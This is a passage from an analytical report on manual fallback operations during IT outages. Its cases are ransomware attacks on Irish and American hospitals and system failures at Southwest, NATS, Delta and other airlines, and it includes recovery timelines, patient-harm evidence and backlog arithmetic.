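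In Ireland, the attack interrupted radiotherapy for 513 patients. Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues (2022), in *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy*, explain that the five public centres had gone paperless and could not tell who was on treatment or how many fractions (treatment sessions) they had received. The centres asked patients through the national media to call. Staff asked callers how many sessions they remembered, telephoned family doctors, and searched the confidential waste for printouts, as Hydro's staff had done. Unaffected private centres took some patients, but each transfer required a new scan and a new treatment plan.

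All five public centres were treating patients again by 30 May, 16 days after the attack, but they were still at half capacity on 8 June. The highest-priority patients in the Dublin network missed one to three working days of treatment, while those in Cork missed a median of six and as many as 17.

*Are you ready for a cyberattack?* (Pinkham, Sala and colleagues, 2021) describes three American radiotherapy departments, including Vermont's, that had the same problem. The table compares them with Ireland's health service as a whole. The figure for Vermont's electronic records comes from *Harder than the pandemic, by far* in Becker's Hospital Review.

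| Case | What failed | What returned, counting days from the attack | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Vermont Medical Center, October 2020 | Records, imaging, email and phones | First radiotherapy machine on day 9, all machines on day 22, electronic records on day 28 | Radiotherapy delays of 2 days to about 2 weeks |
| US department with one machine, March 2021 | Hospital servers | Treatment records on day 2, planning system some weeks later | About 20 patients paused for up to 2 days; fewer than 10 new patients delayed by 2 weeks |
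| US department with six sites, April 2021 | A supplier's cloud service | New local system on all machines on day 20, normal working on day 57 | Most patients delayed by at least 2 days, some by more than 2 weeks |
| Ireland's public health service, May 2021 | All national IT | 99% of applications by day 130 | 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services; 513 radiotherapy patients interrupted |

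The one-machine department recovered its treatment records in two days because it had a clean backup from the night before. The six-site department's own network was never attacked, but the department depended on the supplier's service. The supplier had promised to restore it by the fifth day, but that day it said the repair would take at least another week. Like Colonial, the department could not be sure how long the outage would last. It decided to build its own server from scratch.

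Vermont's physicists wrote software to deliver complex plans without the usual checks, but kept it as a last resort and never used it. They treated some patients by hand using simple beams, with a physicist present and staff calling out each setting. Urgent patients went to another hospital in the network and waited only two to four days. When the old system came back, it showed that three patients had received one fraction too many or too few.

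### Ireland from 14 May 2021

The HSE runs or funds all of Ireland's public health services, with about 130,000 staff and 4,000 locations. In March 2021 an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet that let attackers into the network. They spent eight weeks there before setting off the ransomware at about 1 a.m. on Friday 14 May. By 10 a.m. the HSE had cut the national health network off from the internet and was switching off all its systems.

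Staff lost patient records, laboratory and imaging systems, email and networked phones. HSE managers told PwC that the attackers had encrypted 80% of the HSE's IT. Clinical leaders told hospitals to concentrate on emergency, urgent and time-critical care. Hospitals differed on whether patients should come in or stay at home if they heard nothing. The ambulance service carried on as normal, and the Covid vaccination system, which ran in the cloud, was offline for only a few hours.

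The Irish government refused to pay, but on 20 May the attackers posted a link to a decryption key, and by the next day the HSE's security contractor had confirmed that it worked. The contractor also rebuilt the attackers' program to make it more stable. Yet a month after the attack, the HSE had decrypted fewer than half of its servers.

| Date in 2021 | Days after the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications restored | Community applications restored | Business applications restored |
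|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | 31 | 47% | 48% | 40% | 64% |
| 20 July | 67 | 94% | 85% | 94% | 79% |
| 17 August | 95 | 100% | 95% | 98% | 91% |

By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, 1,075 of the HSE's 1,087 applications were working. Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General used the same 130-day figure in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) and compared it with an average of 70 days. The comparison would be unfair to a national health service if the average includes much smaller organisations, but four months is still a long time for hospitals to be without some of their software.

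Recovery took even longer for some users. Radiotherapy departments waited four months for consistent access to scans, which they had to share on CDs in the meantime, and five months for remote access.

### Why the key did not bring a quick recovery

The HSE had a working decryption key after a week, but recovery took another 123 days. A key makes files readable, but it does not remove the attackers' tools from a server or close the route they used to get in. On 24 May, the HSE and its contractor therefore issued security requirements that every machine had to meet before it could rejoin the network. Staff reconnected at least one suspect system before anyone had cleared it, which could have let the attackers back in.

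The HSE also had no current list of its applications, so staff had to find out who was responsible for each one, which servers it ran on and sometimes what it was for. Many applications depended on others in ways that nobody had recorded. Restoring them in the wrong order wastes time, because a laboratory system is of little use to a ward if the software that identifies patients is still down. The HSE began with seven priority applications from an existing regulatory list, and only later planned the restoration around complete clinical services.

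About 350 IT staff looked after more than 4,500 servers and 70,000 devices, and a few of them held most of the knowledge about particular systems, so everyone else had to wait for them. Hospitals with little IT support of their own also had to wait for the central team, which was restoring national systems first. PwC mentions one hospital that hired an outside firm to check its systems and was providing critical radiotherapy within the first week.

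People could not always use an application once it had been restored. When the HSE's email came back, some staff found their mailboxes empty. The help desk received more than 38,000 requests about email after the attack, over half of them between 20 July and 21 September, when nearly all the servers were already decrypted.

A small organisation may recover much faster. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) describes an American clinic that negotiated a $1.5 million demand down to $435,000 over a weekend and was running again by the end of Monday. A clinic has far fewer machines to clean, and its staff probably know what each one does.

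The key still mattered to Ireland because the attackers had encrypted some of the online backups and the HSE copied data to offline tape only periodically. Once it had the key, the HSE stopped trying to restore from backups. PwC thought that without the key, the HSE would very likely have lost some data for good and taken considerably longer to recover. Other hospitals can't plan on their attackers giving them a key.

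### How much care hospitals keep delivering

Ireland published no figure for its overall output during the attack. The best measurements come from the United States. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. Hospital volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

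Measured the same way as the fuel depot's, the hospitals' output averaged 76–83% of normal in that first week. If the shortfall then fell to two-thirds of its first-week size in the second week and one-third in the third, each hospital lost between 2.4 and 3.4 normal-days of work, less than Colonial or Hydro's larger units lost.

However, the average includes some very mild attacks. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that only 166 of the 374 attacks in the database, which also covers clinics and dentists, disrupted patient care. A hospital that loses all its digital systems, as Vermont did, should expect a fall of more than 24%.

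It is also unclear how much of the recovery was manual. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospital downtime after a successful attack averages more than 24 days, so the typical hospital may have returned to normal volume while its staff were still using paper. But that figure is second-hand and comes from a different group of hospitals. Some hospitals in the Medicare study may have had their computers working again by then.

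Patient volume also doesn't measure changes in the care each patient received. *Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier draft of the study by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, found that Medicare revenue at attacked hospitals fell by 19–41% in the first week, while volume fell by 17–25%. Medicare sets its own prices, so a larger fall in revenue than in volume means that the hospitals were treating less serious cases or doing less for each patient. The draft found little sign that the mix of patients had changed, apart from a smaller share of people with acute cardiovascular emergencies.

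Most of the missing patients went to other hospitals nearby. McGlave and colleagues found that patient volume across the local market barely fell, and estimated that hospitals in one in four American markets felt the effects of a ransomware attack on another hospital during the six years. When ransomware hit Scripps, a San Diego health system, in 2021, its main hospitals diverted serious emergencies elsewhere, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Experts Tell U.S. House Subcommittee Healthcare Unprepared to Respond to Ransomware*.

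Christian Dameff, an emergency doctor at UC San Diego Health, and colleagues found longer waits, more ambulance arrivals and more patients discharging themselves at emergency departments next to an attacked hospital. Abouk and Powell similarly found that emergency visits fell at attacked hospitals and rose at neighbouring ones. Straw and colleagues, who summarise both studies, also cite work showing that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further away for rural hospitals than for urban ones. Diversions could therefore delay rural ambulances much longer than urban ones.

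### Do ransomware attacks kill patients?

The Medicare study contains the strongest evidence that ransomware attacks increase patient deaths. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%. If 3 in 100 of these patients would normally have died in hospital, that increase would bring the number to about 4 in 100.

This result is convincing because it is based on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. They were admitted before anyone knew there would be an attack, whereas patients who arrive afterwards differ from the usual group because ambulances take some of the sickest elsewhere. According to its supplemental appendix, *Hacked to Pieces?* compared attacked hospitals with others that would be attacked at least five weeks later. The comparison hospitals were therefore also the kind that attackers hit, which tend to be busier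 and less rural than other hospitals. In the draft, which mainly used other hospitals in the same state for comparison, no hospital characteristic consistently predicted when an attack would come.

The result could have been different, because health economists have often found that American hospitals overtreat patients, and doing less for a few weeks might have caused no harm. In the draft, the rise in deaths was largest at hospitals with particularly severe attacks, as one would expect if the attacks were responsible.

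The size of the effect is less certain. Seventy-four attacks affected 163 hospitals in the database, and Straw and colleagues report that the researchers attributed 69–76 Medicare deaths to the attacks over six years, about one a month. With so few deaths, the estimated percentage increase can change with the method. In 2023, Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio that the rise was about 20–35%. Deaths in hospital could also increase partly because patients stayed longer and some died on the ward instead of at home. But the count leaves out everyone without traditional Medicare, including nearly all children and most younger adults, as well as people harmed by cancelled appointments.

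It is less clear whether attacks lead to more deaths at neighbouring hospitals. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths among patients admitted there. But Pham and colleagues, also summarised by Straw and colleagues, studied people who went to hospitals near an attacked one after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. This drop probably rests on very few people, since one such survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%. Both findings could be right, because cardiac arrests are a tiny part of a hospital's work and a few extra deaths among them would barely change its overall death rate.

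The newest review, by Straw and colleagues, is better evidence of how harm happens than of how often it happens. It collected 316 harms, 132 from 59 published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. Forty of the studies were qualitative, and the outcomes varied too much to combine into a single estimate. The Reddit posts include alarming claims, such as that a baby died after staff mistook the mother's heartbeat on a monitor for the baby's. Nobody can check an anonymous post like that, but staff may have had reason to stay anonymous, since some said they feared losing their jobs if they reported problems.

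There is good evidence that ransomware attacks cause deaths among patients in the hospitals they hit, but the number is known only roughly. There is not even a rough estimate for Ireland, where PwC found too little data to measure the effect on patients, partly because paper records were still waiting to be entered and partly because Covid was disrupting the same hospitals.

### Four weeks on paper

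The Vermont hospital's staff had often practised downtime, but only for a day or two. "No one is prepared for 28 days," Leffler said, according to Proteus Cyber's *How Vermont's largest hospital now protects patient info*. PwC advises other organisations to work out how they would manage for up to several weeks.

Many of Vermont's young doctors had never written an order on paper, and older colleagues had to teach them. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes the same finding by Zhao and colleagues among trainee surgeons at another attacked trauma centre. The trainees were good with digital systems but struggled with manual ones, and they felt the effects for two months. Their seniors, already busier than usual, had to supervise them more closely. Hydro could call on its pensioners for help, but a hospital could not easily bring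 retired doctors back to work by the next day.

A paper order form also does not warn staff about mistakes. Electronic prescribing can stop a doctor who orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy. On paper, somebody has to ask about allergies, write down the answer and check it each time. One study in the review by Straw and colleagues found that if staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to pick it up later on the ward. Intensive care is especially exposed because its staff often rely on computers to calculate doses. These accounts come from individual hospitals and do not show how much medication error rates rose.

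McCarthy and colleagues found that 3.1% of hip fracture patients developed pressure ulcers in hospital after a cyberattack, up from 2.1% before it. Nurses prevent these sores by regularly moving patients who can't move themselves, and they have less time to do this when they are copying out charts. The increase is only one patient in a hundred, and other pressures on the wards might explain part of it.

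Fatigue set in quickly. Within about five days of the Irish attack, HSE managers were worried enough about burnout to bring occupational health staff into the crisis room and put responders on rotas. Many responders had already worked through more than a year of Covid. Flavin and colleagues report that radiotherapy staff had no normal family life for the first two weeks. Managers at the six-site American department ran two treatment systems side by side for weeks, despite the added risk of confusion, partly because staff were too tired to move every patient's records across.

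Manual work didn't collapse at any of these hospitals, even though Vermont ran without electronic records for 28 days and some Irish services went without particular systems for months. But a hospital can't close its wards when its staff are exhausted, so exhaustion is likely to cause more mistakes and slower care long before the work stops.

Irish clinicians also needed reassurance that they could work without the usual scans and test results. A week after the attack, the State Claims Agency confirmed that the state's insurance scheme would cover decisions they made this way. Maersk had needed a similar concession from customs officials.

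### Typing it all back in

After a hospital restores its computers, it still has weeks of paper records to add to them. Suppose it has 500 inpatients, and each day of a patient's notes takes ten minutes to type in. After a 28-day outage, typing in all the notes would take about 2,300 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Scanning them would be much quicker, but prescribing software can't reliably check a new drug against an allergy recorded in a scanned handwritten note.

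Staff entering the notes also need to know which patient each one belongs to. Irish clinics that could not look up a patient often issued a temporary record number. Somebody later had to match each temporary record to the patient's permanent one, and a wrong match could put one person's test results in another's file.

Vermont's radiotherapy department took about three months to restore its original system and enter the treatments it had given in the meantime. In Ireland, several teams were still matching paper records to electronic ones when PwC delivered its review on 3 December 2021, more than six months after the attack and ten weeks after nearly all the applications were working again. Until they finished, a doctor who saw no entries from the weeks of the attack in a patient's electronic record could not tell from it whether the patient had received no care or the paper notes had not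 yet been entered.

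## Airlines and air traffic control, 2022 to 2026

Southwest Airlines cancelled thousands of flights over Christmas 2022 because it lost track of its crews. It had not been attacked, and its scheduling software never stopped working. Eight months later, a single flight plan shut down the system that processes flight plans for British airspace. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 800 the system normally handled. In both cases manual work fell further behind as the hours passed, whereas hospitals kept treating most of their patients using paper records.

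### Matching crews to flights

A flight needs an aircraft, two pilots and a cabin crew at the same airport at the same time, and the crew must have enough working hours left to finish it. A scheduler can assign ten crews to ten flights in about 3.6 million ways, but most of them would not work because someone is in the wrong city or out of hours. Each day's assignments also determine where every crew will be the next morning.

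Southwest generally assigns its crews to three-day work periods, its chief operating officer told senators (Watterson (2023), in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*). If a crew is due to fly four flights a day and snow stops it from starting, the airline has twelve flights to cover, some between cities with clear skies. A scheduler can send a reserve crew or have the original crew travel as passengers to catch up with its schedule.

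The storm made this necessary for many crews at once. Southwest cancelled almost all its Denver flights from the evening of 21 December to the morning of 23 December, and almost all its Chicago Midway flights from midday on 22 December to the end of 23 December. A quarter of its flight crews start and finish their work at those two airports.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) says the airline cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers. The department's settlement, *Order 2023-12-11* (2023), covers the 13 days from 21 December to 2 January and describes the same flights as "cancelled or significantly delayed". The pilots' union counted 16,700 cancellations, so few of the 16,900 flights can have been only delayed. Southwest was scheduling roughly 4,000 flights a day, so it lost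 the equivalent of a little over four normal days of flights.

### Why telephone calls could not keep up

Southwest used one program to replan its aircraft and passengers and another, SkySolver, to replan its crews. The union's president, Murray (2023), told the same hearing that the first program took little account of crews, so it could produce a plan that nobody was in place to fly. SkySolver could reassign crews only if schedulers had recorded where crew members were, and Southwest was cancelling flights close to departure faster than schedulers could update those records. Its chief executive later said the software had to solve problems "that were already in the past".

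By 24 December, Southwest's schedulers were tracking crews by hand. Pilots and flight attendants phoned in to report where they were, and some spent hours on hold. Southwest could cancel a crew's next flight while they waited, and the scheduler then had to start again. The team that booked hotels for stranded crews also fell behind. Crews without proper rest could not fly the next morning, which left more flights to cover.

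Southwest had enough pilots. Murray said that between 1,000 and 2,500 of them a day were travelling as passengers to get into position, and that very few of the flights the airline cancelled lacked a captain and first officer at the time. Southwest also flew 517 empty aircraft to reposition planes and crews, some on routes where it had just cancelled passenger flights.

Murray blamed years of neglected technology, while Watterson put more blame on the storm and on poor preparation for winter. The evidence mostly supports Murray, although as a union president he has reasons to blame management. Other airlines used SkySolver through the same storm without trouble, he said, and a smaller breakdown in October 2021 had followed a similar pattern after thunderstorms in Florida. In Good Morning America's *It's a mess*, Watterson himself described the later stage as "a crew event that was unique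 to us".

### Cancelling flights to catch up

On 26 December, Southwest cancelled two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. It ran the remaining third smoothly and returned to a full schedule on 30 December.

Cutting the schedule gave schedulers fewer new changes to handle, so they could update their records. It also gave crews and aircraft time to reach the right cities. The cut removed the equivalent of two normal days of flying, nearly half the total loss, but the quick return to a full schedule is good evidence that it worked.

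Murray objected that Southwest had "cut with an axe". It cancelled every flight its records showed as uncrewed, although many of those flights had pilots, which broke more connections between crews and aircraft. With accurate records, Southwest would probably have cancelled fewer flights, but waiting to compile them would have meant more days of disorder. The stronger criticism is that it waited too long to make the cuts, since its schedulers had told colleagues on about 24 December that they could take no more enquiries.

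The U.S. Department of Transportation penalised Southwest $140 million for late refunds, poor telephone service and late flight notices, not for the scheduling failure. The department's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) waived the last $11 million because Southwest had spent $112.4 million on its network control centre, including software that helps return crews and aircraft to their places. Southwest also arranged for extra staff to join the schedulers at the first sign of a backlog.

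### Sixty flight plans an hour

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, an airline filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route passed two navigation points coded DVL, one at Devil's Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in France. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains that the British software confused the two when it searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, so the aircraft seemed to leave that airspace before entering it.

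The software shut down at 08:32 to avoid sending controllers bad data. The backup system ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down as well. Both were out of action within 20 seconds.

Staff at the main control centre could type in flight plans at seven terminals, which they normally used to correct the few plans that the system rejected. Using all seven, they could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with the usual 800.

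Controllers did not feel the full effect at once because their system stored four hours of flight data. But airlines kept changing routes and times, and staff had to correct the stored plans by hand. For safety, they gave priority to aircraft already in the air. NATS, which runs the service, says it lowered the limit on flights as this work grew.

| Time on 28 August 2023 | Flights allowed per hour |
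|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:30 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |
| 15:24 | Limits begin to ease |
| 18:03 | No limits |

The first limit allowed about three-quarters of expected demand, and the last allowed about 6%. Manual output at NATS fell as the stored data ran out, whereas at the fuel depot it rose as the clerks found a routine. The limits applied only to flights leaving airports in Europe and neighbouring regions, so staff still had to handle long-haul aircraft on their way to Britain. About 75% of the flights planned for that day operated, and NATS recorded no safety incidents.

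### More clerks or a faster repair

The review panel asked NATS whether it could expand manual processing. NATS estimated that reaching 80% of the automatic system's capacity would require about 200 more staff, working around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. It also warned that so much typing would lead to more errors. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75–100 million, so the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented a loss of that size every seven to nine years. The estimate came from the company that would have to employ them, but the panel accepted that the expense was not justified.

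A faster repair would have reduced the disruption. The engineer who could restart the hardware was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not contact the software's manufacturer until 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer found a workaround about 20 minutes later, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27. If NATS had called at 09:00 and the remaining work had taken the same amount of time, the system would have been running again before the first limit took effect at 11:00.

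For many passengers, the disruption lasted much longer than the six-hour repair. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that it affected more than 700,000 people, including about 300,000 on cancelled flights. Some did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. August flights have few empty seats. If 180-seat aircraft normally fly 90% full, the 162 passengers from one cancelled flight will fill the spare seats on nine later ones.

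### Delta after the CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty security update that disrupted airlines as well as American hospitals. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike's investigation found that the update required 21 inputs, but its software supplied only 20. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing at startup before they could download a correction. A technician had to start each of these machines in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file.

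Most large American airlines had largely recovered by the end of that weekend, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. If each reset took ten minutes, 200 technicians working eight-hour shifts would need just over four days.

Delta had to reschedule crews as well as repair servers, and Bastian told customers that one of its crew-tracking tools could not process the number of changes that followed the shutdown. A storm had earlier caused much the same problem at Southwest. Even as technicians repaired Delta's servers, the crew problem could grow, because each new cancellation could leave another crew out of place.

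Delta blamed CrowdStrike for releasing an update without proper testing and put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers asked why Delta's competitors had recovered so much faster and said Delta had turned down free on-site help. Delta replied that the offer came almost four days into the outage, after it had restored its critical systems. Microsoft said Delta had also refused its help, and that this was probably because the crew system ran on other companies' technology. Microsoft also suggested that Delta had not modernised its IT as its rivals had, although Delta said it had spent billions of dollars modernising it.

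These explanations are partly compatible. CrowdStrike caused the crash, but that doesn't explain why Delta recovered more slowly than other customers. Delta's heavy use of the affected software may explain some of the difference, and the crew-tracking backlog probably explains much of the rest. If Microsoft was right about where the crew system ran, the volume of changes could have overwhelmed it even if the update never crashed it. All three companies were preparing for litigation when they gave these accounts. Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed its claim of gross negligence to proceed without deciding whether it was true.

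### Check-in desks in 2025 and a national grounding in 2026

Late on 19 September 2025, several European airports, including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin, lost Collins Aerospace software that lets airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. The European Union's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the cause was ransomware. Collins's parent company said airports could reduce the effects by checking passengers in manually, and staff wrote boarding passes and baggage labels by hand. Brussels Airport still asked airlines to cancel about half of the departures planned for 22 September.

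Manual check-in works for one flight, but using it for every flight strains an airport's supply of desks. If a clerk takes four minutes per passenger instead of one and a half, 180 passengers need twelve hours of clerks' time instead of four and a half. Three desks would take four hours to check in the flight instead of 90 minutes. Cancelling half the flights lets the airport give each remaining flight twice as many desks.

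On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* says a technical problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and that the agency acted out of caution. The stop lasted about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day but said not all resulted from the stop, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

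Officials have not settled on one cause. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance, according to Boggs (2026), in *What caused the FAA ground stop?*. The FAA attributed the stop to a flood of data from two sites (Halldale Group, *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). A faulty router could produce such a flood, but three days after the failure officials were also still considering user error and an installation problem. Several other large organisations had outages that month. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest ones were linked or the work of criminals, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

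### When slow work falls further behind

People can do some tasks slowly and still keep up. Whether they can depends on how many jobs arrive each hour and how many they can finish. If a jobs arrive each hour and people finish m, and a is larger than m, then after t hours

backlog = (a − m) × t

If m is at least as large as a, no lasting backlog builds up, even if each job takes far longer than it did on the computer. The table applies this to an imaginary quiet airspace and to the British rates, assuming NATS had not limited flights.

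| Case | Plans arriving per hour | Plans finished by hand per hour | Backlog after 1 hour | Backlog after 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet airspace | 50 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| British airspace, existing staff | 800 | 60 | 740 | 4,440 |
| British airspace, 200 more staff | 800 | 640 | 160 | 960 |

Staff in the first two cases work at the same speed, but only those in the quiet airspace keep up. Even with 200 more people, the British backlog would grow every hour unless NATS turned some flights away. A factory at 80% of normal output is doing well, but if a control centre processes only 80% of its flight plans, its controllers have no information about a growing number of aircraft.

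The backlog would also last well beyond the repair. If the restored system could process 900 plans an hour, the peak rate in the independent review, and 800 new ones arrived each hour, it would clear only 100 old ones an hour. Clearing the 4,440 waiting plans would take about 44 hours, or somewhat less if fewer new ones arrived at night. NATS avoided this backlog by keeping aircraft on the ground, which delayed passengers.

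At Southwest, schedulers' work also went out of date. Suppose schedulers can process 100 crew changes an hour and 80 arrive. If new cancellations make 30 of every 100 decisions useless, the schedulers finish only 70 useful ones and fall behind by 10 an hour. Changes then wait longer and are more likely to go out of date, so the backlog grows faster. If the airline cuts its schedule so that only 20 changes arrive each hour, the same schedulers can clear at least 50 old ones an hour.

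Working through Delta's 40,000 servers and the hospitals' paper notes was a large job, but the backlogs stopped growing once the outage was over, so even slow work would clear them. If a queue keeps growing, the operator has to turn work away early or repair the system quickly. The same applies where AI systems do work at rates people cannot match. Operators can find out in advance which tasks would create a growing queue by counting the jobs that arrive in a busy hour and timing a few people doing them by hand.

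## How long each stage took across the cases

Since 2015, staff with a practised fallback have usually delivered some output within hours of losing their computers, while staff who had to improvise have typically taken between two days and a week. If the work was too fast or too interconnected to do by hand, customers mostly waited for the systems to be repaired. Output varied much more than starting times. Among the improvisers, Colonial reached about 13% of normal output and Hydro's larger units about 90%.

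All times in the table run from the failure. "Unknown" means that no published figure supports an estimate.

| Case | First manual output | Stable manual output | Manual output level | Endurance shown | Digital restoration | Backlog cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's distributors, 2015 | Under 3.5 hours | 3–6 hours | 100% | Over 2 months | Over 2 months | Unknown |
| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 30 minutes | 75 minutes | 100% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
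| Maersk, 2017 | Unknown; some terminals idle 2–5 days | Unknown | Probably under 83% | About 2 weeks | About 2 weeks | Unknown |
| TNT Express, 2017 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | At least 20 days | 2–3 months | Unknown |
| Hydro, three larger units, 2019 | Within 2 days | Over 17 days | About 90% | 6–8 weeks | 6–8 weeks | About 11 weeks (accounts) |
| Hydro, Building Systems, 2019 | 7 days | Over 17 days | 75% and rising | 6–8 weeks | 6–8 weeks | About 11 weeks (accounts) |
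| Colonial, 2021 | 2 days | Not reached | About 13% | At least 3 days | About 6 days | Unknown |
| Attacked US hospitals, average | Hours | Unknown | 75–83% in week one | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vermont hospital, 2020 | Hours | Unknown | Unknown | 28 days | 28 days | About 3 months (radiotherapy) |
| Ireland's health service, 2021 | Hours, for emergency care | Unknown | Unknown | Months, for some services | 130 days | Over 6 months |
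| JLR, 2025 | None | None | No cars | Not tested | 37 days to restart, 11 weeks to normal | Unknown |
| Asahi beer, 2025 | 3 days | Unknown | About 90% in October, then about 78% | 9 weeks | 9 weeks for ordering, over 4 months for logistics | At least 5 months (accounts) |
| Southwest, 2022 | Unknown | Not reached | One-third, after a deliberate cut | About 3 days | 9 days to a full schedule | Unknown |
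| British flight plans, 2023 | At once | Not reached | 7.5% of normal processing | About 4 hours | 6 hours | Up to a week, for passengers |
| Delta, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 5 days | Unknown |
| Brussels Airport, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | About half of departures on one day | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| FAA ground stop, 2026 | None | None | No departures | Not tested | About 5 hours | Unknown |

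The time taken to reach stable manual output is known only for the two Ukrainian cases. Hydro's output was still rising slowly after 17 days, and Colonial finished its repair before its manual work had levelled off.

Most of the endurance figures are minimums because the computers came back before the staff reached their limit. The exceptions are Southwest, whose schedulers could take no more enquiries after about three days, and the British control centre, which had four hours of stored flight data. Both had a queue that grew every hour, whereas the factories and hospitals that lasted for weeks could turn work away or catch up on it later.

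Paperwork took longer to recover than production in every case where both times are known. Asahi was shipping beer on the third day, but five months later it still could not say when it would publish its annual results.

### Testing the three starting positions

A reasonable guess before looking at the cases is that a practised fallback starts within hours and an improvised one produces partial output in two days to two weeks. Work that people cannot do by hand at scale would produce nothing useful until the computers return.

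The guess about practised fallbacks holds for the Ukrainian crews and general hospital care. Where the level was measured, it was at least three-quarters of normal.

For improvised fallbacks, two weeks is too long an estimate for a first delivery but roughly right for reaching a steady level. Colonial, Hydro's larger units, Asahi and Building Systems all delivered something within two to seven days. Maersk's terminals, some of which were idle for up to five days, are consistent with that. Hydro's larger units then took nine days to reach 80–85% and 17 to reach 90%. A reasonable range is therefore two days to a week to start and one to three weeks to level off. The levelling-off range is based almost entirely on Hydro, so another industry could easily fall outside it.

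Neither JLR nor Maersk's automated terminal in Rotterdam seems to have had any output until its systems returned, which fits the guess that work people cannot do by hand at scale stops until the systems are back. The FAA's ground stop is weaker evidence, because the agency stopped departures as a precaution and nobody tried to run them by hand.

Calling JLR's work impossible to do by hand risks circular reasoning, because the evidence is largely that JLR made no cars, and the company has never said whether it tried to work manually. To be useful, the label has to be based on something an operator can measure before a failure, such as how many jobs arrive in an hour and how much each depends on others. British flight planning fits the label because plans arrive far faster than staff can type them in.

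### Cases that fit badly

Staff at the British control centre could start immediately, as people with a practised fallback do, because they routinely used their terminals to correct the odd rejected plan. But they had never needed to enter every plan, so their fallback was only partly practised. Practice with a small share of the work lets staff start quickly, but it is a limited guide to how much work they can handle.

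Southwest is hard to compare with the other cases for a different reason. Its scheduling software never stopped, so it has no digital restoration time in the usual sense. Once it had cancelled two-thirds of its flights, it ran the rest smoothly. People may be able to manage a third of the normal volume of work even when they can't manage all of it.

Hydro's plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium had no formal fallback, but it carried on almost as usual with a binder of printed orders. From the ranges above, we would expect it to have lost at least two days.

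Hospitals show most clearly that these ranges should be given for parts of an organisation rather than the whole. McGlave and colleagues found that revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week of an attack, while patient volume fell by 17–25%. The number of clinicians did not change noticeably compared with other hospitals, so missing staff can't explain the gap. Doctors could examine patients and write notes on paper, but they could not easily order, store and read scans that way. Vermont's radiotherapy department took nine days to bring its first machine back into use, while the wards around it treated patients from the first hour.

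An operator planning for a failure should therefore apply the ranges to each task and expect the slowest essential task to delay the rest.

### What explains the differences

Manual operation requires working local controls, but they don't explain much of the variation in manual output. Hydro's presses worked, as did the machinery in Asahi's breweries and, as far as anyone has reported, in JLR's factories, but manual output ranged from nothing to about 90%. BloombergQuint reported that Hydro's technicians could run their presses but didn't know what to make without the customers' orders.

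That points to records, and Lichtervelde is the best evidence for their importance because other plants with the same owner stopped in the same attack on the same day. Norsk Hydro says that the sales manager there printed the whole order book hours before the company identified the attack, and that staff built a complete manual system on it. The comparison is imperfect because Lichtervelde makes welded tubes, which may be simpler to schedule than extruded parts, and because the manager had worked there for a long time. A long-serving manager who distrusts the computer probably also knows the customers, so some of the apparent benefit of the printed orders may have come from the manager's experience.

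The effect of staff experience is even harder to separate from that of local controls, because companies that kept hand controls mostly also kept people who used them, as Ukraine's distributors did. Hydro's Magnor plant and the Vermont hospital come closest to separating the two, because both still had manual methods but needed older people to teach them to current staff. Neither organisation published its output before and after the teaching, so nobody can say how many days the experience saved.

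Product variety is a poor predictor of whether manual work will succeed, since Hydro coped with 50,000 dies. Dependence between jobs fits the cases better. But the services with tightly linked jobs (car assembly, flight planning and crew scheduling) also had an enormous number of jobs, so it isn't clear from these cases whether the links or the number of jobs makes manual work fail.

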